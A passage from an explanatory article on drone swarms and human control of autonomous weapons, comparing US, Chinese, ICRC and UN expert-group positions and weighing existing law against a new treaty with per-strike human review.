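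The ICRC doesn't propose a maximum number of units per person either. But its restriction on scale is meant to let a person judge each attack, which makes it harder to satisfy with an arbitrary number. If one operator could not judge each attack, the force would have to use fewer drones, spread the strikes over a longer period or add people. After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules.

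### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries have the two largest military budgets, also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

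In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article "The AI arms race has a new front", but this referred to AI in general. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. By comparison, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written summary of the meeting.

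Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would hardly restrict a swarm, because a commander who orders the launch of 2,000 drones is involved in a military decision made with AI. The statement would matter more if the two governments later agreed which decisions a human has to make.

### Existing law or new rules

The table shows whether each policy or proposal would let the drones in the 2,000-drone case attack vehicles in the town without a person approving each strike.

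| Policy or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Attacks in the town without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Internal Pentagon policy, under revision | Possible after senior review, or with a waiver |
| Senate committee's draft | Apparently not yet law | Possible if officials judge human involvement appropriate |
| Expert group's 2023 report | Agreed but not binding | Not ruled out |
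| China's 2022 paper | National position | Possible if someone can stop the drones |
| Red Cross proposal | Not adopted | Prohibited |

Those who would rely on existing law point out that it already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, including weapons invented after states wrote the treaties. New rules could quickly become outdated or ban weapons that kill fewer civilians than artillery does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Negotiators could therefore spend years deciding what a treaty covers.

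They can also doubt that a treaty would work. An inspector could not tell from a drone's airframe whether its software requires human approval for an attack, and a state could remove that requirement with an update on the first day of a war. States that complied might then face others that did not. The White House complains that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

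Supporters of new rules reply that states didn't design the existing ones for machines that select targets. This argument is strong for swarms, because lawyers still disagree about whether 300 strikes are one attack or many and whether someone must be able to call them off. One country's policy cannot settle these questions for others, and the American directive shows how easily a government can change its own policy.

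Earlier weapons treaties give some support to both sides. When CCW talks failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, willing states negotiated separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008. Most countries joined the first and more than a hundred joined the second, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 five European states that border Russia moved to leave the mine treaty because they feared an attack. If the countries building the largest swarms stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence what their allies buy and permit, but it would be weakest in the wars where swarms are most likely to be used.

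New rules are also only worth the effort if they are more specific than the old ones. A treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control would let governments carry on as before. A maximum number of drones per person would be clear, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone checked the targets. With a limit of 16, the mission would need 125 operators, each of whom could still let 16 drones attack without looking at a single target. The limit would also stop one person from sending 100 armed drones to search an empty valley, even if a team approved every strike.

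A rule about strikes would address the problem more directly. It could require a person to judge each target in a populated area and to have at least two minutes to do so. If 100 of the 300 strikes were in the town, this would take about five people, assuming the strikes arrived evenly and each person was busy at most 70 per cent of the time. Some reviewers would still approve targets carelessly, but records of what they saw and how long they looked would make this easier to detect. The expert group could write such a rule by the end of 2028, though any member could block it.
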